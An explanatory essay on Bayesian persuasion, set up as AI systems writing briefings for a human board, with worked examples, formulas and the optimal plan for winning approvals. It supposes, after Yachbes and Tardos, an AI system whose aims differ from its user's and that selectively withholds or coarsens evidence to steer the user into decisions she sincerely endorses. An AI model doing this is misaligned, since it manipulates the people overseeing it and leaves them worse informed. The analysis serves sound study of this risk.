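# Bayesian persuasion: how choosing the evidence steers a rational decision maker

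## Background: how a rational decision maker uses a briefing

Bayesian persuasion is the theory, from economics and game theory, of how one party can change another's decisions by choosing what evidence she will see, without lying to her or relying on mistakes in her reasoning. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, gave it the form that most later work uses. They had prosecutors, lobbyists and salespeople in mind. If AI systems run a company that a human board directs, and also write the briefings the board uses to make its decisions, could the company get the decisions it aims for, and have the board sincerely endorse them, without a single false statement in any briefing?

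AI alignment researchers have begun to apply the theory to such questions. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, model an AI system whose aims differ from its user's. The system observes the facts, while the user knows only the background odds. The system can withhold evidence or make it less precise to influence the user's decision.

The *principal* (economists write "receiver") is the person or board that decides, and the *briefer* ("sender") chooses what evidence the principal will see. *Steering* means moving the principal's choices toward the briefer's aims and away from what she would choose if she could see the facts for herself. *Endorsement* is the principal's sincere judgment that the decision was right and was her own. Under these definitions, a principal can endorse a decision she was steered into.

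### A board that approves or rejects projects

The board in the example receives projects from its company one at a time. Each project is either good or bad. Which one it is is called the *state*, a fact that matters to the decision but that the board cannot observe. The board knows that about three in ten projects are good, so before it reads anything, it assigns each project a 0.3 probability of being good. This probability is its *prior*.

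The board earns one point for approving a good project or rejecting a bad one, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks a project is good with probability $p$, approving earns $p$ on average and rejecting earns $1-p$. So it approves when $p$ is at least 0.5, which is its *approval threshold*. (At exactly 0.5 the board is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent decision maker does what the briefer prefers. This assumption barely affects the result, since a briefer could aim for a probability of 0.501 and do nearly as well.) The briefer earns one point for every approval, whether the project is good or bad.

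The numbers come from Kamenica and Gentzkow, whose own example involves a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who believes 30 percent of defendants are guilty.

With no briefing, the board rejects everything, because 0.3 is below 0.5, and it makes the right decision on 70 projects in 100. Under *full disclosure*, where the briefing always reveals the state, the board approves exactly the 30 good projects and is right every time. A company that wants approvals therefore has some reason to inform its board, but it would like more than 30 projects approved.

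### Bayes' rule on an imperfect test

Most real evidence falls between those benchmarks. Suppose the company runs a pilot study of every project, and the result is favorable for 80 percent of good projects and 30 percent of bad ones. Among 100 projects, 30 are good, and 24 of those get a favorable result. The other 70 are bad, and 21 of those get a favorable result. So 24 of the 45 projects with favorable results are good, and a favorable result raises the board's probability that a project is good from 0.3 to 24/45, or about 0.53. Only 6 of the 55 projects with unfavorable results are good, so an unfavorable result lowers the probability to about 0.11.

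These revised probabilities are *posteriors*, and the arithmetic is Bayes' rule. In symbols, write $\mu_0$ for the prior probability that the project is good and $\pi(s \mid \text{good})$ for the chance of report $s$ when it is. Then the posterior after reading $s$ is

$$\mu_s = \frac{\pi(s \mid \text{good})\,\mu_0}{\pi(s \mid \text{good})\,\mu_0 + \pi(s \mid \text{bad})\,(1-\mu_0)}.$$

The numerator counts the good projects that produce the report, and the denominator counts all the projects that produce it.

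The board now approves 45 projects in 100, of which 21 are bad. It decides correctly 73 times, compared with 70 without a pilot. It would stand by all 45 approvals afterward, because each was the better bet on the evidence it had. Although nobody designed this pilot to influence anyone, the company gets 50% more approvals than it would under full disclosure. The next question is what the company could achieve by designing the pilot to win approvals.

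### Reporting plans

A *reporting plan* is a rule, fixed in advance, that gives the probability of each report in each state. The pilot study is such a plan, fully described by the probabilities of its two reports, which are 0.8 and 0.2 for a good project and 0.3 and 0.7 for a bad one. The *report* is what the principal receives on one occasion. In the literature, the plan is called a "signal", "experiment" or "information structure". The term "signal" is confusing because in ordinary English it would mean the report.

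The briefer can choose a plan without knowing the state. In *Information Design*, Bergemann and Morris (2019) give the example of a doctor who does not know what is wrong with a patient but can still pick a diagnostic test of a given accuracy. The result only has to depend on the patient's condition in a known way.

The definition is broad enough to cover several ordinary managerial choices. The most obvious is which study to run. The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness. A company decides whether to pilot a product in an easy market or a hard one, and each pilot has its own four numbers.

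How coarsely to report is also a choice of plan. Suppose the company's internal review sorts projects into three grades, as follows.

| Grade | Good projects (of 30) | Bad projects (of 70) | Board's posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 15 | 7 | 0.68 |
| Mixed | 12 | 14 | 0.46 |
| Weak | 3 | 49 | 0.06 |

A board that sees all three grades approves only the 22 strong projects. If the company instead merges the top two grades, it reports only "meets the standard" or "does not meet the standard". Of the 48 projects that meet the standard, 27 are good, so the posterior is 0.56 and the board approves all 48. Every label is accurate, and the board knows exactly how the company merged the grades. Approvals more than double, while the board's correct decisions fall only from 78 to 76 in 100. Rayo and Segal (2010), in *Optimal Information Disclosure*, analyze a related kind of pooling, in which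 a sender mixes prospects that are profitable to itself but less relevant to the receiver ("switches") with others that are less profitable but more relevant ("baits"). Kamenica and Gentzkow cite schools that choose a grading policy and agencies that choose a scoring procedure for hospitals as real cases of coarse reporting.

Timing can also influence a decision. *A Theory of Influence* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2005) studies a leader who can gather evidence for free but has no private information, because every finding becomes public immediately. The leader decides only when to stop gathering evidence. One of the paper's examples is the chair of a board, who can keep a discussion open or call the vote.

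The board example shows how much this can matter. Suppose findings on a project arrive one at a time, each correct with probability 0.7. One favorable finding raises the board's belief that the project is good from 0.3 to exactly 0.5, the threshold for approval. If the chair always calls the vote after one finding, the board approves 42 percent of projects. If the chair instead calls the vote immediately after a favorable first finding but asks for two more after an unfavorable one, approvals rise to about 51 percent, because two favorable findings after an unfavorable one also bring the belief to 0.5. The stopping rule works as a reporting plan that brings the board to its threshold for 84.7 percent of good projects and 36.3 percent of bad ones.

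The board has no hidden finding to suspect here. Brocas and Carrillo stress that when someone refuses to pass on a known result, the other side can infer something about it, but it can infer nothing from a decision not to look, because the leader does not know what the next finding would have been. For example, a drug company that must publish all its trials can still decline to run a follow-up. Brocas said in a USC news release, *Too Much Information?* (2008), that a leader can get people to do what the leader wants "just by stopping the flow of information or continuing it".

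### Posteriors must average to the prior

The briefer's freedom has one limit, and it takes only a few lines to prove. Write $P(s)$ for the overall probability of report $s$, which is the denominator in Bayes' rule. Multiplying both sides of the rule by it gives

$$P(s)\,\mu_s = \pi(s \mid \text{good})\,\mu_0.$$

Now add this up over all the reports the plan allows. A good project must produce one report or another, so the terms $\pi(s \mid \text{good})$ sum to 1, and

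$$\sum_s P(s)\,\mu_s = \mu_0.$$

The posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, average to the prior. For the pilot study, the average is 0.45 × 24/45 + 0.55 × 6/55 = 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30, which equals the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this requirement *Bayes plausibility*.

So no reporting plan can make a rational board more optimistic on average. If some reports raise its confidence, others must lower it. The essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* shows this rule being broken in the witch trials that the confessor Spee observed. If the accused woman fled, the court took that as proof of her guilt, and if she stayed, it concluded that the devil had kept her from leaving. The court became more confident of her guilt either way, so it was not learning from what she did.

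The average leaves the *spread* of the posteriors free. The 0.3 can come from 30 reports in 100 that prove the project good and 70 that prove it bad. It can come from 5 reports that prove it good and 95 that lower the board's probability slightly, to about 0.26. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that averaging to the prior is the only restriction Bayes' rule imposes: for any set of posteriors and frequencies with the right average, some reporting plan produces it. The proof is a recipe. To produce the posterior $\mu_s$ with frequency $P(s)$, set

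$$\pi(s \mid \text{good}) = \frac{\mu_s\,P(s)}{\mu_0}$$

and do the same for bad projects, with $1-\mu_s$ and $1-\mu_0$ in place of $\mu_s$ and $\mu_0$.

Suppose the briefer wants the board to believe the project has a 0.6 probability of being good after a high report and 0.1 after a low one. These probabilities average to the prior of 0.3 only if the high report arrives 40 percent of the time. The study must therefore produce a high report for 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.3 = 80 percent of good projects and for 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.7, or about 23 percent, of bad ones. Bayes' rule allows such a study, though the company may not be able to find a real one.

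The board rejects at a confidence of 0.3, and it also rejects at 0.1 and at 0. A report that lowers its confidence from 0.3 therefore loses the company no approval, while one that raises it to 0.5 wins an approval. This is why the briefer gains from spreading the board's confidence above and below 0.3. If the board's response were proportional to its confidence, the gains and losses would cancel. With the board's actual response, the best plan wins 60 approvals in 100.

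### The rules the briefer obeys

In the basic model, the briefer chooses its reporting plan before it learns the state and cannot change the plan afterward. It must report every result in full, including results that hurt its case. It cannot pay the principal or change what she gains from a decision. The principal starts from the same prior as the briefer, sees which plan the briefer chose, and knows why.

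People tend to find that last rule surprising. Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible, but this knowledge does not protect the defendant because the judge has already taken it into account. Once she knows the probability of each result for the guilty and for the innocent, knowing the motive behind the design does not help her infer anything more about this defendant from a given result. The motive would be informative if it gave her grounds to doubt that the plan is as described or that the report is complete, but the rules exclude both doubts.

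These rules are demanding for a real company, and whether anything binds a real briefer to its plan is a separate question. They are still a useful starting point because they exclude the usual explanations for a briefer's influence. If the board's decisions still move toward the company's aims, the cause can't be lies, hidden results or gullibility.

### Where the theory came from

The mathematics behind Bayesian persuasion dates from the 1960s. Between 1966 and 1968 Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, partly with Richard Stearns, wrote a series of reports for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency about games that two players repeat many times while only one of them knows which game it is. According to Forges (2019), in *Games with incomplete information*, a main theme was that US forces would reveal their information by using it. The reports contained the averaging rule, which game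 theorists call the "splitting lemma", but they reached a wide readership only with Aumann and Maschler's *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (1995). Brocas and Carrillo published their work on stopping in a journal in 2007, and Rayo and Segal followed in 2010. In 2011 Kamenica and Gentzkow stated the problem for any finite number of states and very general preferences, with a briefer who commits to its plan. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey, credits the technique to Aumann and Maschler and the version with commitment to Kamenica and Gentzkow. Forges adds that the two settings differ more than the shared mathematics suggests, because Aumann and Maschler's informed player already knows the state and must have no reason to lie about it. The wider field is now called "information design", a term that Bergemann and Morris take from a 2015 paper by Taneva.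 They use it for problems in which a designer informs many players at once, and treat Bayesian persuasion as the case with a single player.

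## Calculating how far chosen evidence can move one decision

The judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example starts from the same prior as the board, 0.3, and like the board she only wants to be right. If the prosecutor's investigation always uncovered the truth, the judge would convict 30 defendants in 100 and be certain each was guilty. But she will convict once the probability of guilt reaches 0.5, so such an investigation would make her more certain than the prosecutor needs her to be.

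The prosecutor can get some innocent defendants convicted by choosing forensic tests that incriminate every guilty defendant and some innocent ones. Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. She knows the tests' error rate, so each innocent defendant they incriminate lowers her confidence that the others they incriminate are guilty. If the tests incriminate the 30 guilty defendants and 10 innocent ones, her confidence is 0.75 and she convicts all 40. With 30 innocent defendants, it is exactly 0.5 and she still convicts the whole group. With 31, she would acquit them all. The prosecutor therefore gets the most convictions from tests that incriminate all of the guilty and 30 of the 70 innocent defendants, a rate of 3/7. The judge then convicts 60 percent of defendants, although she knows that 70 percent are innocent.

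The same numbers solve the company's problem. It recommends approval for every good project and for 3/7 of the bad ones.

| Company's recommendation | Good projects (of 30) | Bad projects (of 70) | Board's posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 30 | 30 | 0.5 |
| Reject | 0 | 40 | 0 |

The company could do this with an internal review that every good project passes and that three in seven bad projects also pass. The statement "This project passed our review" would be true whenever the company made it, and the board could know the review's exact error rates. The board would approve 60 projects in 100, compared with none if it received no briefing and 30 under full disclosure.

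### Who gains from the best plan

The board makes 70 correct decisions in 100 by approving the 30 good projects and rejecting 40 bad ones. It would also have made 70 by rejecting every project unread, so it gains nothing. The table compares this with the other plans for the same 100 projects, including the pilot study and the merged grades.

| Reporting plan | Approvals | Correct decisions | Sum |
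|---|---|---|---|
| No briefing | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Pilot study | 45 | 73 | 118 |
| Merged grades | 48 | 76 | 124 |
| Full disclosure | 30 | 100 | 130 |
| Company's best plan | 60 | 70 | 130 |

The last column follows from an inequality that Yachbes and Tardos prove for an AI system that wants its user to answer "yes" as often as possible. If each approval and each correct decision earns one point, a good project earns two points when the board approves it and none when the board rejects it. A bad project earns one point either way, for the approval or for the correct rejection. With 30 good projects and 70 bad ones, the total can't exceed 130.

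Full disclosure and the company's best plan both reach 130, because under both the board approves every good project. The best plan wins the company 30 more approvals than full disclosure, all of them mistakes by the board. Yachbes and Tardos also show that the board's result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. For any single yes-or-no question on which the user wants only to be right, the AI system's best plan leaves the user exactly as accurate as they would be with the prior alone.

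### The ceiling is the prior divided by the threshold

Write $p$ for the prior, $t$ for the approval threshold and $A$ for the share of projects the board approves. Every report that leads to approval gives the board a posterior of at least $t$. So projects that are both good and approved make up at least $tA$ of the total. But good projects make up only $p$ of the total, which means

$$tA \le p, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad A \le \frac{p}{t}.$$

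When $p$ is below $t$, the briefer reaches this ceiling by recommending every good project and a fraction $\frac{p(1-t)}{(1-p)\,t}$ of the bad ones. For the board, the ceiling is 0.3/0.5 = 60 percent and the fraction is 3/7. When $p$ is at or above $t$, the board approves every project without a briefing, so the company cannot gain by giving one.

If approving a bad project loses $c$ compared with rejecting it, and approving a good one gains $g$, approval is worthwhile when the probability that the project is good is at least the threshold $c/(c+g)$. In an example from Bergemann and Morris, a government wants a firm to invest. The firm loses 1 by investing in a bad state and gains 0.55 by investing in a good one, and it considers the two states equally likely. Its threshold is 1/1.55, or about 0.645, so the government can get it to invest at most 0.5/0.645, or 77.5 percent, of the time. The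 government achieves this by recommending investment whenever the state is good and 55 percent of the time when it is bad.

A real briefer would not want to rely on an indifferent board, and can add a safety margin while losing few approvals. If the company aims for a posterior of 0.55, it still wins approval 0.3/0.55 = 54.5 percent of the time. The board also does somewhat better, making about 75.5 correct decisions in 100. Dughmi and Xu (2015) build a margin into their version of the prosecutor example in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion*. One defendant in three is guilty, and the prosecutor claims guilt for slightly less than half of the innocent. The judge then strictly prefers to convict, and the conviction rate stays just below two thirds.

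A principal might also be imprecise, and take any action whose expected payoff is within a small amount of the best. *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response* (2024) gives an efficient method for finding the briefer's most robust plan against such a principal when the principal has few actions to choose from. For the board, the expected payoff from approving is $2\mu - 1$ points higher than from rejecting at a posterior of $\mu$. If the board might settle for anything within 0.1 of the best, the company has to raise the posterior to just above 0.55 to guarantee approval. Imprecision of that size loses the company between five and six approvals in 100.

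### Concavification, step by step

The counting argument works because the board has two options and the company cares only about approvals. *Concavification* is a geometric method for finding the best plan for any preferences.

The calculation starts with a graph of the briefer's payoff. The horizontal axis is the board's posterior, from 0 to 1, and the vertical axis is the company's expected payoff when the board acts on that posterior. The graph is a step: the payoff is 0 when the posterior is below 0.5 and 1 when it is 0.5 or higher.

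A reporting plan can be drawn on the same graph. Each report produces a posterior, so it corresponds to one point on the step, and a plan with two reports corresponds to two points. The plan's average outcome lies on the straight line between them, at a position that depends on how often each report occurs. Bayes plausibility requires this average to lie directly above 0.3, and its height is the approval rate.

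The line for full disclosure runs from height 0 at posterior 0 to height 1 at posterior 1, so its height at 0.3 is 0.3. The line for a plan with posteriors of 0.1 and 0.6 has a height of 0.4 there, and the line for the pilot study, with posteriors of about 0.11 and 0.53, has a height of 0.45. To make the line as high as possible at 0.3, the company should move the left end as far left as it will go, to 0, and the right end back to the edge of the step, at 0.5. The height at 0.3 is then 0.6.

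Repeating the exercise for every possible prior traces out the lowest curve that lies on or above the original graph and never bends upward, like a string stretched tight over it. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this curve the *concave closure*. For the board, its height is $2\mu$ up to a posterior of 0.5, where it reaches 1, and it stays at 1 from there on. The closure's height at the prior is the best the briefer can do with any plan, and the gap between the closure and the original graph at that point is the gain from choosing the evidence. For the board, the gap is 0.6 at a prior of 0.3 and zero at any prior of 0.5 or more.

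The best plan produces the posteriors at which the string touches the graph on either side of the prior. Here they are 0 and 0.5, and 0.5 must occur 60 percent of the time for the average to equal the prior of 0.3. The recipe for turning posteriors into a plan then gives an "approve" report a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 1 for a good project and 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7 for a bad one.

*The Persuasion Duality* (Dworczak and Kolotilin, 2019) shows how to confirm that a plan is optimal. The method extends the straight part of the string across the whole graph and treats its heights at the two ends as prices, which are 0 for a bad project and 2 for a good one. At any posterior $\mu$, the company earns at most $2\mu$. So 30 good projects and 70 bad ones can earn at most 30 × 2 + 70 × 0 = 60 approvals, and a plan that earns 60 must be optimal. Good projects are the company's scarce resource,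 and each has a price of 2 because it wins approval for itself and for one bad project.

### The same problem as a linear program

With two states the graph is a curve, and with three it is a surface over a triangle. Nobody can draw it for many more states than that, but a computer can solve the same problem as a linear program, which maximizes a weighted sum subject to constraints on other weighted sums.

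The first step is to replace reports with recommendations. If two different reports both lead the board to approve, the company can merge them into one that reads "approve". The merged posterior lies between the two original ones, so it is still above the threshold and the board still approves. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that whatever a briefer can achieve with any plan, it can also achieve with one recommendation for each action.

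Let $x_g$ and $x_b$ be the probabilities that the company recommends approval for a good project and for a bad one. The company maximizes

$$0.3\,x_g + 0.7\,x_b$$

subject to

$$0.3\,x_g \ge 0.7\,x_b \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.7\,(1-x_b) \ge 0.3\,(1-x_g).$$

These are the *obedience constraints*, which require each recommendation to be worth following. The first requires the projects recommended for approval to include at least as many good ones as bad ones. The second requires the projects recommended for rejection to include at least as many bad ones as good ones. Raising $x_g$ increases approvals and loosens both constraints, so the company sets it to 1. It then raises $x_b$ to 3/7, the highest value the first constraint allows.

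The constraints describe every way a briefer could influence the board, whatever the briefer wants. If we plot $x_b$ against $x_g$, the obedient plans fill a triangle with corners at no information, full disclosure and the company's best plan. Bergemann and Morris draw the corresponding triangle for their firm, then give the firm a private clue about the state and assume that the government can tailor its recommendation to what the clue shows. A clue that is right 60 percent of the time leaves the triangle unchanged, because the firm would not have acted on it alone. More accurate clues shrink it. Under their constraints, the highest probability of investing in the bad state falls from 55 percent to 46.5 percent when the clue is right 70 percent of the time, and to 15.5 percent when it is right 90 percent of the time.

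Dughmi and Xu write the program for any number of states and actions. Let $\lambda_\theta$ be the prior probability of state $\theta$, and $\varphi(\theta,i)$ the probability of recommending action $i$ in that state. Action $i$ is worth $s_i(\theta)$ to the briefer and $r_i(\theta)$ to the principal. The briefer maximizes

$$\sum_{\theta}\sum_i \lambda_\theta\,\varphi(\theta,i)\,s_i(\theta)$$

subject to, for every recommended action $i$ and every alternative $j$,

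$$\sum_\theta \lambda_\theta\,\varphi(\theta,i)\,\bigl(r_i(\theta)-r_j(\theta)\bigr) \ge 0.$$

The probabilities for each state must also sum to 1.

One of their examples shows that a briefer can gain from hiding information without being selfish. An investor who cares only about short-term returns must choose one of two stocks. Each stock is equally likely to have a short-term return of 0 (low), slightly more than 1 (moderate) or 2 (high). The financial adviser cares only about the long-term return, which is 1 for moderate stocks and 0 for the others. If the adviser reveals everything, the investor picks the stock with the higher short-term return, which is moderate one time in three. Revealing nothing gives the same odds. The adviser's best plan is to recommend the moderate stock when there is exactly one, and otherwise to recommend a stock at random. The recommended stock then has a slightly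 higher expected short-term return than the other, so the investor follows the advice and gets a moderate stock five times in nine.

Dughmi and Xu prove that computing the briefer's exact best payoff is "#P-hard" when the available actions have independent payoffs drawn from different distributions. Nobody knows an efficient method for #P-hard problems, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. This difficulty gives the principal little protection, because Dughmi and Xu also give an efficient method that comes as close to the best plan as the briefer likes. It needs only random samples of past cases, but it works only if the principal will follow advice that is very slightly worse for her than the alternative.

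### When steering pays and what the best plan looks like

Kamenica and Gentzkow's propositions extend the features of the board example to other preferences. Their first proposition is that a briefer gains from choosing the evidence if some piece of news would move the principal to an action the briefer prefers, and if she strictly prefers her default action before hearing any news. Her strict preference lets the briefer offset occasional good news with frequent, slightly bad news that doesn't change her action, as the company does with the board. If no news would move her to an action the briefer prefers, no plan helps the briefer.

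When the principal has a finite number of options, the second condition holds for almost every prior, so a briefer with anything favorable to reveal can nearly always gain. But the gain may be tiny, and it can shrink toward zero as the principal has more options, because a principal with finely graded choices responds a little to every piece of news.

The shape of the payoff graph determines how much the briefer should reveal. If the graph curves upward everywhere, a line joining any two points on it lies above the graph between them, so the briefer does best by spreading the posteriors as far apart as possible, which means full disclosure. If it curves downward everywhere, any spread lowers the briefer's average payoff, so it is best to reveal nothing. In an earlier version of the paper, Kamenica and Gentzkow apply this to two extreme cases. The graph curves upward when the briefer and principal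 want exactly the same thing, and downward when their interests are directly opposed. The step-shaped graph in the board example does neither, so the company's best plan reveals some of the truth.

Their lobbying example shows both results in one setting. A politician wants to set policy at the socially best level, and a lobbyist wants a mixture of that level and a fixed target of its own. If the socially best level gets more than half the weight in the mixture, the lobbyist should fund a study that reveals everything. If it gets less than half, the lobbyist should fund no study. The choice doesn't depend on how extreme the fixed target is, because the lobbyist suffers that part of the loss whatever the politician learns. Partial disclosure is much more likely to be useful for a yes-or-no decision than for a sliding scale like this one, because the briefer can aim for the threshold at which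 the decision changes.

Two further propositions describe the best plan. According to the first, the principal takes the briefer's least favored action only when she is certain that it is right. In the board example, this means the board never rejects a good project. If it did, the company could move that project to the approved group, which would add an approval and raise the board's confidence in the rest of the group.

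The other result is that if the best plan leaves the principal uncertain, she is indifferent between two actions. (Kamenica and Gentzkow rule out some special cases in which the briefer is indifferent.) If the board strictly preferred to approve, the company could add a few more bad projects to the approved group without changing the decision. Together, the two results predict that rejections are always right and approvals are barely justified, which someone could check against a company's record. The second result weakens if the principal has private information, because the briefer then can't tell exactly where her threshold lies.

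A briefer following its best plan can look very frank. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the example of a car salesman who tells some customers that a car is not for them. The remaining customers then trust him more, ideally just enough to buy. The company likewise advises its board to turn down 40 of every 100 of its own projects. Because it is right about all 40, the board has good reason to follow its other 60 recommendations.

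Bringing the two sides' preferences closer together can make the briefing less informative. A board with a threshold of 0.9 would approve at most 33 projects in 100, of which about 3 would be bad. If the board came to share more of the company's enthusiasm and lowered its threshold to 0.5, the company could get 30 bad projects approved. The more cautious board gets better information because the company needs stronger evidence to win its approval.

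### Why the board does not lose on average

Under the company's best plan, the board is right 70 percent of the time, the same as with no briefing. No briefing can make that figure lower, as a second graph shows. The graph plots the board's expected score against $\mu$, its probability that the project is good. Rejecting has an expected score of $1-\mu$, a line that falls from 1 to 0, and approving has an expected score of $\mu$, a line that rises from 0 to 1. The board chooses the option with the higher expected score, so its score follows the upper edge of the two lines, a V with its lowest point at $\mu = 0.5$. A line joining any two points on a V never passes below it. So if the posteriors average to 0.3, the average score can't be lower than the score at 0.3, which is 0.7.

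The argument works for any set of actions because the principal's best payoff is the upper edge of a set of straight lines. Intuitively, she could ignore the report and do what she would have done anyway, so if she acts on it, she must expect to do at least as well.

The V also shows why the company's best plan doesn't benefit the board. The plan's posteriors, 0 and 0.5, lie on the same straight arm of the V as the prior, so on average the board does no better than it would with the prior alone. A report benefits the board only if it can move the board past the bottom of the V, to a posterior at which the board strictly prefers to approve. The pilot study did this with a posterior of 0.53, and the board made three more correct decisions as a result.

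The guarantee is only relative to having no briefing. Compared with full disclosure, the board makes 30 fewer correct decisions in every 100. The guarantee also assumes that the briefing doesn't replace evidence the board would otherwise have gathered, and that the principal knows the reporting plan and applies Bayes' rule correctly. It covers one person making one decision, and a group that votes can end up worse off. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that, given this result, people whom persuasion systematically harms are probably not fully rational.

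A rational decision maker could also have the wrong prior. Suppose the board believes that 30 percent of projects are good when the true figure is 20 percent, and the company runs the same plan as before. Of 100 projects, the board approves all 20 good ones and 3/7 of the 80 bad ones, which is about 34. It is right about 66 times. Without the briefings, it would have rejected every project and been right 80 times. The briefings made its decisions less accurate even though it reasoned correctly and received no false reports.

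The error does this damage only if the board overestimates the share of good projects. If 40 percent of projects were really good, the same plan would lead the board to the right decision about 74 times in 100, compared with 60 if it rejected everything. A board that wants the guarantee to apply has to know the base rate, ideally from someone other than the party that writes the briefings. With an inflated prior, it would still expect to lose nothing, because the V argument holds for the averages it calculates from that prior.

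### When the two sides start from different priors

So far the company and the board have shared a prior. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) lets their priors differ. Each side knows the other's prior and thinks it mistaken, but neither rules out any state. The two sides agree on how likely each report is in each state.

The two posteriors then move together in a fixed way. Let $p^B_\theta$ and $p^P_\theta$ be the briefer's and the principal's prior probabilities for state $\theta$. If a report leaves the briefer with posteriors $q^B_\theta$, the principal's are

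$$q^P_\theta = \frac{q^B_\theta\, r_\theta}{\sum_{\theta'} q^B_{\theta'}\, r_{\theta'}}, \qquad \text{where } r_\theta = \frac{p^P_\theta}{p^B_\theta}.$$

The formula doesn't depend on the reporting plan. With two states, it implies that the two sides' odds differ by the same factor before and after any report. If the company thinks 60 percent of projects are good and the board thinks 30 percent, their odds are 3 to 2 and 3 to 7, which differ by a factor of 3.5. An "approve" report that brings the board to even odds therefore brings the company to 3.5 to 1, or a probability of 0.78.

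Disagreement therefore gives the briefer no new sets of posteriors to choose from. The company's best plan is also unchanged, because only the board's beliefs enter the obedience constraints. But under that plan the board expects to approve 60 percent of projects, while the company expects it to approve 77 percent. The company also expects the board's posterior to average about 0.39, above the board's prior of 0.3, because posteriors average to the prior only for someone who holds that prior.

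With three or more states, disagreement about their probabilities can make steering worthwhile when it otherwise wouldn't be. In Alonso and Câmara's example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a new policy, and the bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit he expects from it. The benefit is 1, 1.5 or 2. The politician gives these values probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, so she expects 1.1. The bureaucrat gives them 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50, so he expects 1.7. If they shared a prior, no test could change his average effort. Because they don't, she expects a test that revealed everything to lower it from 1.7 to 1.1, so she would prefer no test to that one.

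She can do better with a test that reveals only whether the benefit is exactly 1.5. If it is, his effort falls to 1.5. If it isn't, only 1 and 2 remain, and he considers 2 five times as likely, so his effort rises to 1.83. He thinks the second result has a probability of 0.6, so he still expects an average of 1.7. She thinks it has a probability of 0.9, so she expects an average of 1.8. The test helps her because she is more confident than he is of the result that favors her. Alonso and Câmara prove that such a test exists for almost every pair of priors when there are at least three states and the principal's action depends only on an expected value, even if the two sides' interests are completely opposed.

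They take no position on whose prior is correct, but whether the test helps or hurts the bureaucrat depends on it. In the example, his payoff is the policy's benefit times his effort, minus half the square of his effort. Under his own prior, the test raises his average payoff from 1.445 to 1.458, so he has reason to welcome it. If the politician's prior is correct, the test lowers the bureaucrat's average payoff from 0.425 to 0.342, because it usually leads him to work harder on a policy whose benefit is only 1.

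## Checking whether the briefer is bound to its reporting plan

Every figure so far depends on the company keeping to its reporting plan once it knows whether a project is good. Under its best plan, it must advise the board to reject 40 bad projects in every 100, although it would rather have them approved. *Commitment* means that something stops the company from changing its recommendation after it learns a project's quality.

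Suppose nothing binds the company to its reporting plan. When it finds a bad project that it should report as "reject" under the plan, it writes "approve" instead, because the board approves any project with that report. It does this for all 40 such projects, so every project now arrives with an "approve". The report then leaves the board's probability that a project is good at 0.3. A board that foresees this rejects every project, so approvals fall from 60 to zero.

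Economists call this kind of communication *cheap talk*. The briefer picks a message after learning the state, nobody can check it, and the message doesn't directly affect anyone's payoff. Crawford and Sobel set out the standard model in 1982. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) explains how cheap talk changes the concavification graph when the briefer cares only about the principal's action. Every message such a briefer uses must give it the same payoff, since otherwise it would always send the one with the higher payoff. It can therefore join two points on the graph only with a flat line. The company's best plan needs a sloping line, from a payoff of 0 at posterior 0 to a payoff of 1 at posterior 0.5, and no flat line between points on the graph passes above zero at the prior of 0.3.

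The board is right 70 times in 100 whether it ignores the company or follows the company's best plan. Commitment therefore gains the company 60 approvals without making the board right more often. This gives the company good reason to look for ways to bind itself, and the board should not treat an offer to do so as a concession unless it also has a say in the plan.

### Evidence the company can withhold but not fake

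Some of the information in a briefing can be checked. Suppose the company can prove that a good project is good, cannot forge a proof, and is free to say nothing. It will show proof for all 30 good projects, so the board will conclude that any project without proof is bad. The outcome is the same as under full disclosure, even though disclosure is voluntary.

*Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) credits separate 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom with the general result that a briefer who can prove any true claim ends up disclosing all their evidence. This is called *unraveling*. A briefer with the best possible facts shows them, so silence suggests facts that are worse than the best. That gives a briefer with the second-best facts a reason to show those, and so on down, until only a briefer with the worst facts has nothing to gain by speaking.

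When evidence is checkable, commitment has the opposite effect from the one it has under cheap talk, and the board does better if the company is not bound to a plan of its own choosing. If the company could bind itself in advance, it would promise never to prove that a project is good, and to prove that 40 of the 70 bad ones are bad. It would then stay silent about 30 good projects and 30 bad ones, and the board would approve all 60.

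Unraveling also depends on how the board reads vague statements. In the earlier example, the company merged its strong and mixed grades into "meets the standard". Suppose it can now prove either that a project meets the standard or the project's exact grade. If the board treats "meets the standard" as the average of the projects that do, it approves all 48 of them, and the company has no reason to single out the strong ones. If the board instead assumes that "meets the standard" means "mixed", its posterior is 0.46 and it rejects. The company must then identify the 22 strong projects to get them approved. In each case, a company that expects the board's reading has no reason to depart from the behavior described. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) calls the second kind of reader "maximally skeptical", meaning she gives each message the worst interpretation consistent with its being true.

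A skeptical decision maker can only draw out what the briefer has learned, though. In the same paper, a briefer who chooses privately what to investigate never acquires news better than the minimum it needs. If the company can certify a review result that puts a project at 0.5, it has no reason to investigate further. The board would receive everything the company knows, but that would be little because the company chose not to learn more.

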